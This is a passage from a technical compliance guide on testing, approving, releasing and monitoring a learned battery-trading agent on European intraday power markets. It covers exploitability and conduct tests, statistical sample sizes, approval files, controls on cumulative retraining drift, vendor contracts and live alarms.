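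The report also covers whether another participant could trick the algorithm into moving prices drastically. Testers can freeze the example agent and train an opponent to profit from it, much as Xu and colleagues do to measure exploitability. Training may reveal, for example, that three small buy orders make the agent raise its bids sharply. If the opponent finds no way to profit, the agent may be robust, or the opponent may not have trained for long enough.

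All these tests should also be run on a policy that is known to manipulate. The developers can build one by writing layering into its rules, and compliance can check whether the tests detect it. If they don't, a clean result for the real policy is very little evidence that it doesn't manipulate.

### How much testing is enough

Daily trading results vary so much that a real improvement can take years to confirm. Suppose a new policy would earn €500 a day more than a known benchmark, and its daily results have a standard deviation of €5,000. The firm wants a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. It also wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The number of days it needs is

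$$n = \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84) \times 5{,}000}{500}\right)^2 = 28^2 = 784$$

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to the chosen significance level and power. With weekly retraining, the firm would replace the policy 112 times before the test was complete.

*Data-Driven Stochastic Optimal Control* tested its strategy on 30 randomly selected days. With the example agent's standard deviation, a 30-day test would reliably detect only improvements of about €2,560 a day or more.

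Replaying the old and new policies on the same days requires much less data, because a good or bad day in the market affects both. If the daily difference between them has a standard deviation of €1,000, 32 days are enough to detect an improvement of €500. These calculations assume that the days are independent. In practice a volatile week affects several days in a row, so the firm needs more days or a statistical test that allows for this, such as the one Abate and colleagues used. The comparison also has the same weaknesses as the replay, so the extra profit might disappear once other traders respond.

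Rare breaches raise a different problem, since a test may find none even if the policy sometimes commits them. Suppose the policy goes through 3,000 independent simulated runs, each covering the trading in one quarter-hour product, without a breach. The 95% upper bound on the breach rate p is the value at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{3000} = 0.1\%$$

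The agent trades 96 products a day, so a breach rate of 0.1% would mean about one breach every ten days. The true rate may be far lower, but 3,000 clean runs are too few to show this. The firm would need about 105,000 clean runs to lower the upper bound to one breach a year.

The runs also have to be independent. Simulating all 96 products on 31 days gives nearly 3,000 runs, but products on the same day share weather, power-station failures and price forecasts. If a breach happens only on days with negative prices and none of the 31 days has any, the test has little chance of finding it. It is better to spread the runs over many days. The firm can also run extra tests on unusual days, but it must then adjust the estimated breach rate for how often such days really occur.

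The bound also depends on how many breaches the surveillance rules detect. If they detect only half, the upper bound doubles to 0.2%, or about one breach every five days. The firm can roughly estimate the detection rate using the manipulative test policy, though a learned policy may find a subtler method than the one developers wrote into the test.

Computing time need not prevent a firm from running many of these tests every week. Schaurecker and colleagues replayed a full year of trading in 86 minutes on a single processor. A reactive simulation takes longer, but the firm can run many copies at the same time.

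### Who runs the tests and what they report

The developers should run the early tests, because they know the policy best and have to fix most of the faults these tests find. They should not run the final tests alone, because they have usually spent weeks trying to make the policy pass. In the example agent's firm, the risk department holds the final test data and runs the last replay and the stress cases. Compliance chooses the conduct tests and examines the orders they flag. A small firm could give these tasks to a developer who did not work on the policy, or to an outside specialist.

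Under ESMA's briefing, as CMS summarises it, compliance staff at investment firms should have at least a general understanding of how their firm's algorithmic trading systems operate. In practice, the people who review the results do not need to be able to build a neural network, but they should be able to ask why a simulated trader behaves as it does, or why the test period leaves out last winter.

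If the firm buys its agent, it has to check the vendor's tests, and Nord Pool's report recommends repeating the check after each substantial update. The vendor may have tested the agent on a one-hour battery in another country, so the buyer should at least replay the agent with its own battery's limits and run its own conduct tests.

Nord Pool's report recommends that a final test report cover what the firm tested, the results, and any warning signs it found and resolved. The firm should also document and explain any departure from its standard test procedure. For a learning agent, the test report also needs to state how many candidates the developers tried and which data they used, because a reader cannot judge a profit figure without this information. The table shows what the example agent's report might contain.

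| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Version and data | Policy 31, which the developers trained on data up to 2 August |
| Selection | The developers trained 20 candidates and chose the one with the highest replay profit |
| Profit | The training procedure earned €150 a day more than the approved baseline over 52 test weeks, with a 95% interval of €47 to €253; picking the best of 20 equally good candidates would produce about €98 by luck |
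| Simple alternative | A forecast-based optimiser earned €60 a day more than the baseline |
| Stress cases | The policy passed 41 of 42; on the day the clocks change, it sent orders for the wrong delivery period, and it passed after developers corrected the software |
| Conduct | The tests found no breach in 3,000 independent runs, so the upper bound is 0.1% per run; they detected the manipulative test policy in 94 of 100 runs |
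| Departures from procedure | The firm did not repeat the conformance test because the connection software had not changed |
| Gaps | The simulator has no data on how other traders react to buy orders above 25 MW |
| Responsibility | The names of the people who ran each test and the date they finished |

The entry on gaps is the one developers are most likely to leave out, although it has practical use. If the simulator has no data on large buy orders, for example, the firm can limit the policy to 25 MW when it first trades live and collect the missing data before raising the limit.

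## Approving a new policy and each later change

When the test report is ready, someone with the authority to refuse has to decide whether the policy may trade. Hand-written software might need two or three such decisions a year. The example agent gets a new policy every Monday, so its firm also has to decide which of those policies need the whole procedure.

### The approval file

The file that Nord Pool's report recommends includes the plain-language description of the algorithm, which the firm can also give to an exchange or regulator that makes an inquiry. The example agent's developers wrote this description before training, so they now have to check that it matches the trained policy. Suppose it describes an agent that stores cheap power and sells it later, but the tests show the policy buying and reselling power for the same quarter-hour 40 times a day without charging the battery.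 The developers then have to change either the policy or the description.

The file also contains an assessment of how the strategy may affect the market, how it may interact with the firm's other algorithms, what it does when few others are trading, and whether it could amount to any type of abuse in ACER's guidance. The assessment should cover quiet hours separately, because a 50 MW order may be unremarkable at 18:00 but larger than the rest of the order book at 03:00.

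Next come the final test report and a list of differences from the previous version. For hand-written software, reviewers can read the edited lines. After a retraining the code is identical, and the only difference is in a file of numbers, perhaps millions of them, that mean nothing to a reader. The developers therefore have to describe the change in behaviour, for example like this:

> Policy 32 makes the same decision as policy 31 in 98% of the test situations. It sells less before 17:00 and more after 19:00. It sends 14 messages per trade instead of 11. The attached list shows the 20 decisions that changed most.

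The file also lists the agent's limits. Before the reviewers approve a range for a limit, such as a maximum order size of 5 to 12.5 MWh, the developers should test the agent at both ends.

The remaining items in the file mostly concern people. The stop procedure sets out when staff should use the kill function, who may trigger it and who approves the agent's return to the market. The list of access rights covers everyone who can deploy the agent or change its parameters. A developer who can copy a policy straight to the live server can bypass the checks in the rest of the file, so the training software should have no write access to that server. The monitoring plan explains how staff will monitor the agent once it trades, and whether the existing alerts suit the new version. If policy 32 sends more messages than policy 31, an alert set for policy 31 may sound all day.

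The approval file also has to identify exactly which policy the reviewers approved. A file name is not enough, because someone can save a different policy under the same name. A hash, a short code that software calculates from a file's contents, is more reliable because in practice it changes whenever the contents do. The live system can recalculate the policy's hash and load the policy only if the hash matches the one in the approval file.

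### Who signs

Nord Pool's report allows either a committee or a single person to give final approval, ideally with senior management, risk, legal, compliance and IT taking part. Approvers are responsible within the firm for the deployment, while national law determines who is responsible for a breach of REMIT. For investment firms, RTS 6 is more specific and requires a person designated by senior management to authorise each deployment or substantial update.

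A committee brings more knowledge to the decision, but each member may assume that someone else has checked the difficult part. The example firm tries to prevent this by tying each signature to a specific statement.

| Signatory | What the signature confirms |
|---|---|
| Head of the trading desk | The description matches what the desk wants, and someone will watch the agent whenever it trades |
| Risk | The policy passed the final tests, and the limits suit the battery and the losses the firm can bear |
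| Compliance | Compliance chose the conduct tests, examined the orders they flagged and could defend those orders to the regulator |
| IT | The policy on the live server has the same hash as the tested one, and the access list is correct |
| Designated senior manager | The other four have signed, and the policy may trade until the stated date under the stated conditions |

The developers answer questions but do not sign the approval. Legal joins when the agent enters a new market or the firm buys it from a vendor. A firm with five employees cannot fill all these roles, but it can at least require approval from someone who did not train the policy.

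One condition might be the temporary 25 MW cap imposed because of the gap in the test report. If the approval has no end date, a policy that nobody replaces will keep trading under an approval based on last year's market.

### Challenging a model that someone else built

Compliance sign-off provides little assurance if the person signing cannot question the developers. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), which covered ten firms that trade on their own account, found that compliance staff at some firms challenged developers on how an algorithm would behave in the market, while staff at others lacked the technical knowledge to do so. Some firms also considered conduct risks more in post-trade surveillance than in testing.

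Nord Pool's report says risk and compliance staff should understand the algorithm well enough to challenge the developers on its practical implications. ESMA's briefing makes investment firms responsible for adequately explaining how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. Compliance staff can test whether the developers know what the policy does, even if nobody can fully explain a neural network.

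Compliance can test, without mathematics, how well the developers understand the policy. It picks 20 market situations and asks them to write down what the policy will do in each, before anyone runs it. Suppose they predict 17 correctly, but in the other three the policy bids for power although the battery is full. There may be a harmless reason, such as a sale in the preceding quarter-hour that will make room. If the developers cannot find one, they do not understand the policy well enough to release it, even if its profit figures are good.

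Compliance should also ask for the evidence least favorable to the policy, such as its worst week in the replay or the orders that came closest to triggering the layering rule. It should also ask the developers what test result would have made them withdraw the policy. If they cannot name one, they probably set out to confirm that it worked.

Such questions require time and some independence. Nord Pool's report advises against tying the pay of compliance staff directly to the trading department's results. For a full approval, the example firm sends out the file three working days in advance, and if the file is late, the old policy keeps trading. This default makes it much easier to refuse approval, because the battery is not left idle.

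### Whether retraining is a material change

Under ESMA's briefing, a change is material if it may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk or compliance, and investment firms must test, timestamp, approve and record every material change. The briefing also lists changes after which it would be good practice to consider retesting. These include new decision rules, new markets, different risk controls, replacement data feeds and "Retraining or modifying machine learning components".

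ESMA seems to leave room for routine retraining without a full approval each time, provided that the firm keeps track of the total change. Read strictly, its definition of a material change would cover every Monday's policy, because it includes any modification that may alter behaviour and the firm retrains the agent so that it will behave differently. But in the same passage ESMA warns that minor changes from recalibration could accumulate, unchecked, into a material change in a model's output that nobody has tested. This implies that some recalibrations are too small to be material by themselves.

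The warning comes almost word for word from *PS6/23* (2023), the policy on banks' models from the PRA, Britain's bank supervisor. Some respondents had objected that automatically recalculating test results for models that recalibrate themselves would take a lot of computing and might be impractical for algorithmic trading. The PRA kept the expectation but moved it into its general principle on model changes. According to a summary by the consultancy KPMG, *PRA model risk management principles* (2023), firms should assess the sum of these changes over a sufficiently long period. The respondents' objection is weaker for a battery agent, because its replays need little computing time. Neither regulator's warning sets a threshold for how much change is too much.

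Banking rules are more developed on this point, but they apply only by analogy. The European Banking Authority's *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards On amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026) covers the models banks use to calculate credit risk. It sorts changes into three classes: those that need a supervisor's approval, those the bank must report at least two months in advance, and those it may report afterwards. Recalibrating a model counts as a change even if the only reason is new data, but running new data through an existing model does not.

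The example agent's policy likewise stays the same when it reacts to new prices but changes when it is retrained, so the developers cannot skip the tests by arguing that they only updated the data. The EBA also treats some redesigns as material whatever their measured effect, including a switch from a simple linear model to a neural network, because the new model is harder to interpret and challenge. An electricity firm making that switch would have the same reason to repeat the full approval, even if the two models placed nearly identical orders in the tests.

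### How small changes add up

To measure the effect of retraining, the firm can keep a fixed set of market situations and run each new policy on all of them. For two policies π and π′ and N situations s, the share of decisions on which they differ is

$$D(\pi,\pi') = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\pi(s_i)\neq\pi'(s_i)\big]$$

where the term after the sum is 1 if the decisions differ and 0 if they match. Suppose the firm treats a difference of more than 10% as material, and each Monday's policy differs from the previous Monday's on 2% of decisions. Every retraining passes easily. But a decision can differ from the approved baseline's if any of the retrainings since then has altered it, so after six weeks

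$$D(\pi_0,\pi_6) \le \sum_{k=1}^{6} D(\pi_{k-1},\pi_k) = 6 \times 2\% = 12\%$$

where π₀ is the baseline. By week six the agent may be over the threshold, although no single step came near it.

The difference from the baseline reaches its maximum of 12% only if each retraining changes the agent's decisions in different situations. If the retrainings keep switching the same few decisions back and forth, the difference could stay close to zero. The last column of the table shows a case in between, in which each retraining changes the decisions in a random 2% of situations and no changed decision returns to the baseline's.

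| Week | Difference from the previous week's policy | Largest possible difference from the baseline | Difference if the changes are random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 2% | 4% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 2% | 6% | 5.9% |
| 4 | 2% | 8% | 7.8% |
| 5 | 2% | 10% | 9.6% |
| 6 | 2% | 12% | 11.4% |

After a year of random changes, the agent would decide differently from the baseline in about 65% of situations and still have passed all 52 weekly comparisons.

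The remedy is to compare each new policy directly with the approved baseline, and to move the baseline only after a full approval. In week six the firm would then run every test and convene the signatories. If they approve the policy, it becomes the new baseline and the count starts again. A policy can cross the threshold without being bad, since the market may have changed and an unchanged policy might then be worse.

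The measure has weaknesses that a firm should deal with before relying on it. Because the agent chooses prices, almost every decision changes slightly with each retraining, so the firm has to ignore small differences, say those under €1 per MWh. If each weekly retraining lowers the agent's offers by €0.90, the weekly comparison finds no altered decisions, yet by week six every offer is €5.40 below the baseline's. With a tolerance like this, the 12% maximum no longer holds, and only a direct comparison with the baseline reveals the change.

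The average change can also be small when the changes are concentrated in one kind of situation. If 200 of 10,000 situations are price spikes, a retraining that changes only those 200 decisions scores 2%. The firm should therefore apply the threshold separately to price spikes, negative prices, quiet hours and any other group of situations that matters. It also has to add new situations as the market changes, and should then run both the baseline and the new policy on the enlarged set, because figures from the old set are not comparable.

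No regulator has set the 10% threshold, so the firm has to justify its own figure. It can start by training two policies on the same data from different random starting points. If they differ on 6% of decisions, a 5% threshold would mostly flag differences caused by chance. Starting each retraining from last week's policy reduces this random variation, but it produces the small, steady changes that can accumulate.

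The same problem affects conduct tests. Suppose the baseline triggers the layering rule four times in 10,000 simulated sessions, and the firm allows each new policy up to 50% more flags than the one before. After six weekly changes, it could have accepted a policy with about 46 flags. The firm should set a fixed limit on flags and run the conduct tests every week, even when very few decisions have changed, because a policy can start layering by changing only a small share of its decisions.

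### Sorting changes into classes

A firm needs to decide in advance which tests and signatures each kind of change requires, because developers eager to release a change will tend to see it as minor. The table gives a scheme for the example agent. Full approval requires the whole file and all five signatures.

| Change | Example | Testing | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | A new routine for splitting orders | Conformance tests and stress cases; every test if the code affects the choice of orders | Full if it can affect orders; otherwise IT and a second developer |
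| Reward | The cost of battery wear falls from €10 to €8 per MWh | Every test on the retrained policy | Full |
| Inputs | A wind forecast from a new supplier | A check for leaked data and inside information, then every test on the retrained policy | Full; compliance approves the data source before training starts |
| Scope | A second bidding zone | The same tests as for a new agent | Full |
| Limits | A wider price collar | A replay showing which orders the old and new limits block | The desk within an approved range; risk and compliance beyond it |
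| Tests | The threshold for altered decisions rises from 10% to 15% | The old and new tests on past policies, including the one built to manipulate | Risk and compliance |
| Data refresh | Monday's retraining, with the same code, reward and inputs | The comparison with the baseline, a replay, stress cases and conduct tests | The designated manager if the policy stays within set bounds; otherwise full |
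| Emergency fix | A repair to software that misreads trade confirmations | Tests of the repaired part before the agent restarts; the rest within days | Two people on call, then the usual approval for that kind of change |

The row on scope follows a practice the FCA found at many firms. When they took an algorithm into another market, they gave it the same review as a new one, even if it had been used for years elsewhere.

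Loosening and tightening a limit both need care. ESMA expects risk and compliance to take part in any revision of the hard blocks on orders. For a firm that trades only spot power, letting the desk adjust these blocks within a range that both departments have approved in advance seems compatible with this. A firm under RTS 6 might prefer to let the desk adjust only the soft blocks. Tightening a limit can also cause harm, for example by blocking a purchase that the agent needs to make after a battery failure.

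The row on tests is easy to forget. The EBA requires a bank to give notice before it makes its validation more lenient, for example by dropping a test without replacing it or lowering a pass mark, but allows notice afterwards if the change makes validation stricter. A trading firm could adopt the same rule. Developers whose retrained policies keep failing a test may have good reason to change it, but someone else should decide.

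Developers can also avoid a full approval, intentionally or not, by splitting a change into small pieces. To prevent this, the EBA requires banks to group similar model changes and assess their combined effect. If the example agent's developers lowered the imbalance cost in the reward by 3% a week for two months, the firm should treat that as a single cut of roughly a fifth. Likewise, if they present one agent as 96 separate strategies, one for each quarter-hour, the firm should treat them as one.

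Someone other than the developers should check the classification. The EBA gives this task to a bank's internal validation staff, and the FCA found that some firms look for material changes wrongly classed as minor. The example firm's risk department could pick five changes classed as minor each month and run the full tests on them. If any of them alters the agent's orders, the classification scheme has a gap.

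### Emergency changes

Suppose the agent starts misreading trade confirmations and no longer has a correct record of what it has sold. The first step is to stop it, which should not require approval. The trading desk then manages the open positions by hand, which gives the developers time to look for the cause.

Stopping the agent usually costs less than people fear. The example battery would earn about €6,500 a day if it made the same yearly profit per MWh as the 40 MWh battery that Schaurecker and colleagues simulated, and a trader can recover some of that manually. Stopping on a day of extreme prices would lose more money, but a hasty repair would also do more damage that day.

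The next option is to return to an earlier approved version. This works only if the latest release introduced the fault and the old version still runs. If the developers have added an input since then, the old policy needs the software it was released with. The firm should therefore keep one earlier version installed and test it regularly with current data. Returning to an earlier version would not help in the example, because the fault is in the connection to the exchange, which every version uses.

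Article 11 of RTS 6 requires a designated person to review any material change before it reaches the live system, with no exception for emergency repairs. The depth of the review must be proportionate to the magnitude of the change, and the article does not mention urgency. A firm can therefore give a one-line correction a short review at any hour, but it cannot shorten the review of a new policy just because it is in a hurry. Spot traders are not bound by this rule but would do well to follow it.

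In the example firm, a second developer reads the repair, and the risk manager on call authorises it once the agent has passed tests of the repaired part. The agent restarts with a maximum order of 10 MW. This authorisation lapses after five working days unless the repair has gone through the usual tests and approval. Traders, risk and compliance all need to know about the repair before the restart, or the next shift may mistake the repair's effects for another fault. RTS 6 requires investment firms to have procedures for telling all three about changes in how the firm's systems work.

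The emergency route should not be available for retraining. If the policy itself is causing the trouble, the firm can stop it or go back to an earlier one, and an emergency does not make an untested policy safer. The firm should also count how often it uses the route. Two or three emergency repairs a year are plausible, but fifteen suggest developers are using the route to avoid the normal procedure.

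### Approving every version

The simplest regime is to put every retrained policy through the full procedure. The firm can then show a complete file and signatures for whichever policy was trading at any moment, and it never has to argue about whether a change was material. This regime also fits the strict reading of ESMA's definition. Some firms in the FCA's review come close to it by having a senior manager approve every change to an algorithm, however small.

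The drawback is that full approvals take a lot of work, and the volume lowers the quality of review. If each approval takes 12 hours of staff time, 52 a year take 624 hours. People who have approved 40 nearly identical files are unlikely to read the forty-first closely. The EBA reports a similar problem on a larger scale. Banks had to seek approval for so many model changes that the work strained supervisors' resources, delayed improvements and left less capacity for investigating emerging risks. The EBA's answer was to class fewer changes as material and rely more on measured effects. Those approvals came from supervisors, but a firm's own staff face the same shortage of attention.

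A firm that prefers this regime can retrain less often. Approving a new policy every month instead of every week would save 40 approvals, or 480 hours, a year. At €80 an hour, that is €38,400, so weekly retraining would have to earn at least €105 a day more than monthly retraining to cover the extra approvals. The firm can estimate the difference in earnings by replaying both schedules over the past year. Schaurecker and colleagues refitted their strategy only once a month and still improved its profit, so weekly retraining is not obviously worth the extra work.

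### Approving the retraining procedure in advance

Under the second regime, the signatories approve the method that produces the policies. The file fixes the code, the reward, the inputs, the period that the training data cover, the number of candidates and the rule for choosing among them. It also sets bounds that each new policy has to meet. Software trains the policy, runs the tests and compares the results with the bounds. Those for the example agent might look like this:

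| Measure | Bound for each Monday's policy |
|---|---|
| Decisions that differ from the approved baseline's | At most 10% overall and within each group of situations |
| Layering flags | At most 10 in 10,000 new simulated sessions; the baseline had 4 |
| Replay profit over the past 12 weeks | No more than €200 a day below the baseline's on the same days |
| Messages per trade in simulation | At most 20 |
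| Stress cases | The policy passes all of them |
| Check on the tests themselves | They reject the policy that developers built to manipulate |
| Time since the last full approval | At most 13 weeks |

If a policy fails to meet any bound, the previous one keeps trading until someone has examined why. The bound on flags has to allow for chance variation. If flags occur independently, a policy no worse than the baseline would exceed a bound of 6 about one week in nine, often enough that people would soon stop taking the failures seriously. It would exceed a bound of 10 about once in 350 weeks.

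Under this regime, people review the reward, the tests and the unusual weeks, where their attention has some effect. The same standard applies every Monday, even when compliance staff are on holiday. Four full approvals a year take 48 hours, whereas weekly ones would take 624.

The argument against automatic acceptance is that it depends entirely on the tests. If they miss a form of manipulation, the software will release a manipulative policy that no one has reviewed. A fault in the testing software could let every policy through, which is why the bounds include a weekly attempt to get a known manipulative policy through the tests. After 30 weeks without a problem, staff may also forget that the procedure can fail. The risk department can counter this by examining one automatically accepted policy a month as if it had missed a bound.

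The legal position also depends on what the agent trades. Article 5a of REMIT requires tests but does not mention approvals, so this regime looks defensible for a spot trader as long as the tests are good. It is riskier under RTS 6, which requires a designated person to authorise each substantial update and a review before each material change. ESMA's guidance on material changes does not discuss approving retraining in advance, and a firm that relied on advance approval alone would be assuming that no retraining within the bounds is material.

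The safer course is to add a short human decision. Each Monday the designated manager reads a one-page comparison of the week's results with the bounds, then authorises or refuses the release. This takes ten minutes a week, or about nine hours a year. That is reasonable for a policy that differs little from its baseline, since the depth of review may follow the size of the change. The decision also settles whose name goes into the change log when a scheduled program, rather than a person, has started the retraining.

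### Forbidding learning in live trading

Both of those regimes assume that the policy stays frozen between releases. A ban on live learning makes this a rule by forbidding the agent to adjust its policy during the day from the results of its own trades. The firm still has to choose one of the other two regimes for its releases.

The case for the ban on continued learning is strong. A policy that keeps learning is no longer the tested version after its first update, and it may update hundreds of times in a day. Any of those updates could be a material change under ESMA's definition. A frozen policy may still place misleading orders, but it will not learn to place more of them because they were profitable. Investigators can also rerun a frozen policy on its logged inputs, whereas with a policy that keeps learning they would first have to reconstruct the exact version in use at the time.

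A frozen policy, however, adapts slowly. If a large power station closes on Tuesday, the agent trades until the next Monday with a policy that was never trained on a market without it. The policy still reacts to current prices and forecasts, which limits the harm, and a firm can also retrain and test an extra policy in midweek. Any extra profit from live learning is still speculative, because almost all published trading results come from replays and simulations.

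The ban is also narrower than its name suggests. The agent can still learn from live trading, up to a week late, through weekly retraining on its own trading records, but the firm can test what the agent has learned before using it.

For the example agent, the evidence favours a frozen policy, a retraining procedure that the firm approves in advance and reapproves every quarter, and a manager's decision each Monday. A firm without a reactive simulator or reliable conduct tests should instead retrain monthly or quarterly and approve every version, because it would have too little evidence to support its bounds. Policies that learn while they trade could become acceptable if someone found a way to test each update before it took effect, but the updates would then be very frequent releases under the second regime.

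### Algorithms from a vendor

A firm that buys a trading agent is still responsible for the agent's orders, so Nord Pool's report recommends that the buyer put each purchased algorithm and each substantial update through its own approval process. However, the FCA found that some firms using third-party algorithms did not properly understand how the vendor had developed them and relied on the vendor's simulations.

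Nord Pool's report lists questions for vendors, including several about updates. A buyer should ask whether the vendor describes each update and gives the reason for it, how the vendor tests it, and who can change the software on the vendor's servers. Other questions are about behaviour, such as what the algorithm does when it meets an identical one in the market. This matters for batteries because a popular product may be trading on both sides of the same order book. The buyer should also ask which parameters it can adjust and what happens at the ends of their ranges.

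Vendors often refuse to disclose the model itself, and they usually have the right to. The PRA accepts that a vendor need not reveal proprietary details to a bank, but it expects the bank to have enough documentation to validate its own use of the model. The same standard suits an electricity firm. Before approving the algorithm, the firm needs to see what it does with the firm's own battery and limits, but does not need the network's parameters.

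The most useful thing to ask for is therefore a test version that accepts any market situation and returns the orders the algorithm would place. With this the buyer can run its fixed set of situations, its stress cases and its conduct tests, and compare each update with the approved baseline exactly as it would for its own policy. The vendor should also answer these questions in writing:

- Which data does the algorithm use, and do any of them come from other customers?
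- Does it maximise this customer's profit alone, or the combined profit of several?
- How often does the vendor retrain it, and does it learn between updates?
- Has the vendor tested it for layering and other abuse, and what did the tests find?
- Will the vendor let an independent expert examine the model in confidence, and explain the strategy to a regulator that asks?

If the vendor refuses both the test version and the expert, the buyer has no good basis for approving the product. The buyer could instead use it to suggest orders to a trader who decides on each one, or choose another supplier.

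The contract has to make the vendor's answers enforceable. ESMA expects an investment firm to be able to monitor, suspend or terminate an outsourced algorithm without the vendor's consent or intervention, and to take an active part in setting the limits on its orders. A buyer of a spot-trading agent should ask for the same rights. It also needs notice of every update, for example ten working days, and the right to stay on the old version until it has finished testing the new one. A vendor that runs one version for all its customers may be unable to offer that right, in which case the buyer has to suspend the agent when the update arrives and trade by hand until it has approved the new version. The contract should also cover access to logs. Judging by the questions in Nord Pool's report, a vendor should be able to supply them in a usable form within 24 hours.

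A buyer can check whether the vendor announces updates as promised. A frozen policy that makes no random choices always produces the same order in the same situation. The buyer can therefore send the same 100 situations to the test version every night, provided the contract requires that version to match the live one. If any order differs from the previous night's, something has changed, and the buyer can suspend the agent and ask the vendor what it was.

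## Releasing, monitoring and stopping the agent

A newly approved policy has traded only in replays and simulations. The firm still needs to see how it performs on live data and with traders who respond to its orders. A cautious firm first runs the policy without letting it send orders, then lets it trade small amounts. Once the agent trades at full size, people have to monitor it and be able to stop it, even though it can send orders faster than anyone can read them.

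### Running the new policy without orders

In a parallel run, the new policy receives the same live inputs as the old one and records the orders it would place, but only the old policy trades. The new policy should have no login for the exchange, because a setting that switches off its orders could be misconfigured.

The parallel run mainly tests the data. In the firm's database, a wind forecast may carry the time 16:40 although it arrived at 16:43, so the policy has less information in live trading than it had in the replay. If the new policy differed from the old one on 2% of decisions in the tests but differs on 9% in the parallel run, the live inputs probably differ from the test data, and the developers should find out how before the policy trades. They can also run the logged inputs through the copy of the policy in the test system, which should produce exactly the same orders as the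 parallel run.

Only the old policy controls the battery, which complicates comparison with the new one. If the old policy sells at 17:00 and the new one would have waited, the battery soon holds less charge than it would have under the new policy. Developers can give the new policy the real battery's charge at every step, which makes individual decisions comparable. Or they can give it a simulated battery, which shows how it would manage a whole day. But then they have to assume which of its orders would have been filled, so its estimated profit is no more reliable than a replay's.

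After a full approval, there is time to run the agent in parallel for two weeks, which include two weekends. After a routine Monday retraining, the policy would be out of date before it traded if it had to wait that long. A four-hour parallel run on Monday morning is enough to catch a broken input, and the designated manager can decide on the release at noon.

### A hundred hours at a tenth of the size

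Nord Pool's best-practice report suggests limiting the mandate of new algorithms, for example with the "100-10 rule", which caps an algorithm's positions at 10% of its intended mandate for the first 100 hours. For the example agent, the cap is 5 MW, or 1.25 MWh per quarter-hour. If a fault makes the agent sell at €100 per MWh below the market price, it loses €125 on an order at the cap, compared with €1,250 on a full-size order.

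The rule limits the damage well but finds only common faults. A hundred hours cover 400 quarter-hour products. If a fault affects each product independently with probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once is

$$1-(1-p)^{400}$$

| How often the fault occurs on average | Chance of seeing it in 400 products |
|---|---|
| Once a day | 98% |
| Once a week | 45% |
| Once a month | 13% |
| Once a year | 1% |

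To have a 95% chance of seeing a once-a-month fault, the firm would have to trade at 5 MW for about 90 days. The 100 hours may also miss whole types of day. If they start at noon on Monday, they end at 16:00 on Friday, before the policy has traded on a weekend.

The firm also learns little from small orders about how the market responds to large ones. It could therefore raise the limit in steps, for example to 25 MW for two weeks and then to 50 MW, and compare the market's response at each step with the simulated response. Nord Pool's report leaves the length and size of the limited mandate to each firm and warns that the mandate does not replace testing.

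Leaving the other 45 MW idle for 100 hours would cost about €24,000 if the battery normally earns €6,500 a day. The old policy can trade that share instead, using 90 MWh of the storage and leaving 10 MWh for the new one. The firm then has two agents in the same order book, and one may buy what the other sells. Such a trade only makes the market look more active, and regulators may treat it as a wash trade, a form of manipulation. The software should block any order that would match another of the firm's orders.

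The full 100 hours are too long for weekly retraining, because each policy would spend 100 of its 168 hours at a tenth of its full size. The example firm therefore applies the 100-hour rule only after full approvals, and limits a routine Monday policy to 25 MW until noon on Tuesday.

### Watching the agent trade

Nord Pool's report interprets the monitoring duty in Article 5a of REMIT primarily as a duty to check that the algorithm works as intended and causes no disruption. It recommends an automatic alarm, possibly an audible one, when an algorithm exceeds a set limit or another statistical measure the firm considers worth watching in real time. The table shows possible alarms for the example agent.

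| Signal | Alarm |
|---|---|
| Limits | The pre-trade controls block three orders within ten minutes |
| Position | The agent's record of its trades differs from the exchange's for more than a minute |
| Inputs | The price forecast has not changed for 20 minutes, or a day's inputs differ greatly from the training data |
| Decisions | The agent differs from the approved baseline on more than 15% of decisions over four hours |
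| Messages | The agent sends more than 20 messages per trade, or its average trade falls below 0.5 MWh |
| Profit | The firm cannot explain more than €1,500 of the day's profit or loss |

The position alarm follows a rule in the European Commission's RTS 6 that requires investment firms to reconcile their logs with the trading venue's records, in real time if the venue supplies the data in real time. This reconciliation would quickly reveal that an agent had misread its trade confirmations.

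A dead data feed is easy to detect, but a gradual change in the market is not. One common measure for such changes is the population stability index. Testers divide an input's values into ranges and compare how often each range occurred in the training data, e, with how often it occurs now, a:

$$\text{PSI}=\sum_i (a_i-e_i)\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}$$

Suppose the gap between the best bid and the best offer was below €2 in 70% of the training data, €2 to €5 in 25% and above €5 in 5%. Today the shares are 40%, 35% and 25%. The population stability index is 0.52, and by a common rule of thumb anything above 0.25 is a large shift. The policy may still trade well, but its developers trained it mostly on a market with narrower gaps.

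The index is calculated separately for each input, so it can miss an unusual combination. High prices are normal at 18:00 and an empty battery is normal at 22:00, but the policy may rarely have encountered the two together. To help detect such combinations, the firm can run the approved baseline on the live inputs, without acting on its decisions, and count how often they differ from the live policy's. Since both policies are frozen, a sudden rise in disagreement means that their inputs have changed, even if no single input looks unusual.

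The order-to-trade ratio needs a second measure beside it. Traders told Nord Pool that they responded to limits on this ratio by placing very small orders, such as 0.1 MWh. This lowered the ratio but greatly increased the number of orders and trades. Suppose the example agent normally sends 14 messages to sell 12.5 MWh in one trade, for a ratio of 14. If it split the sale into 125 orders of 0.1 MWh and each found a buyer at once, the ratio would fall to 1 while the number of messages rose to 125. A policy with a penalty on the ratio could learn to split orders this way by itself, so the table also has an alarm for small trades.

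Unexpected profit deserves as much attention as unexpected loss. Suppose the agent buys 100 MWh when the market's average price is €70 per MWh and, after energy losses, sells 81 MWh when the average is €130. It would earn €3,530 at those prices. If it earns €5,200, the extra €1,670 came from trading at better prices than the average. Either skilful timing or layering could explain this. Nord Pool's report advises traders to write down the background to an exceptional profit, or to a profitable trade made just before important news. The agent cannot do this itself, so someone on the desk has to investigate and record the findings.

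Too many alarms can be as bad as too few. If software checks 20 measures every minute and each check has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the desk gets about 29 false alarms a day. With one real fault a month, that is more than 860 false alarms for every true one. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI software auditors, notes that false alarms often lead people to stop using an automated aid. The example firm therefore sounds an alarm only for the first three signals in the table, and the desk reviews the others at set times.

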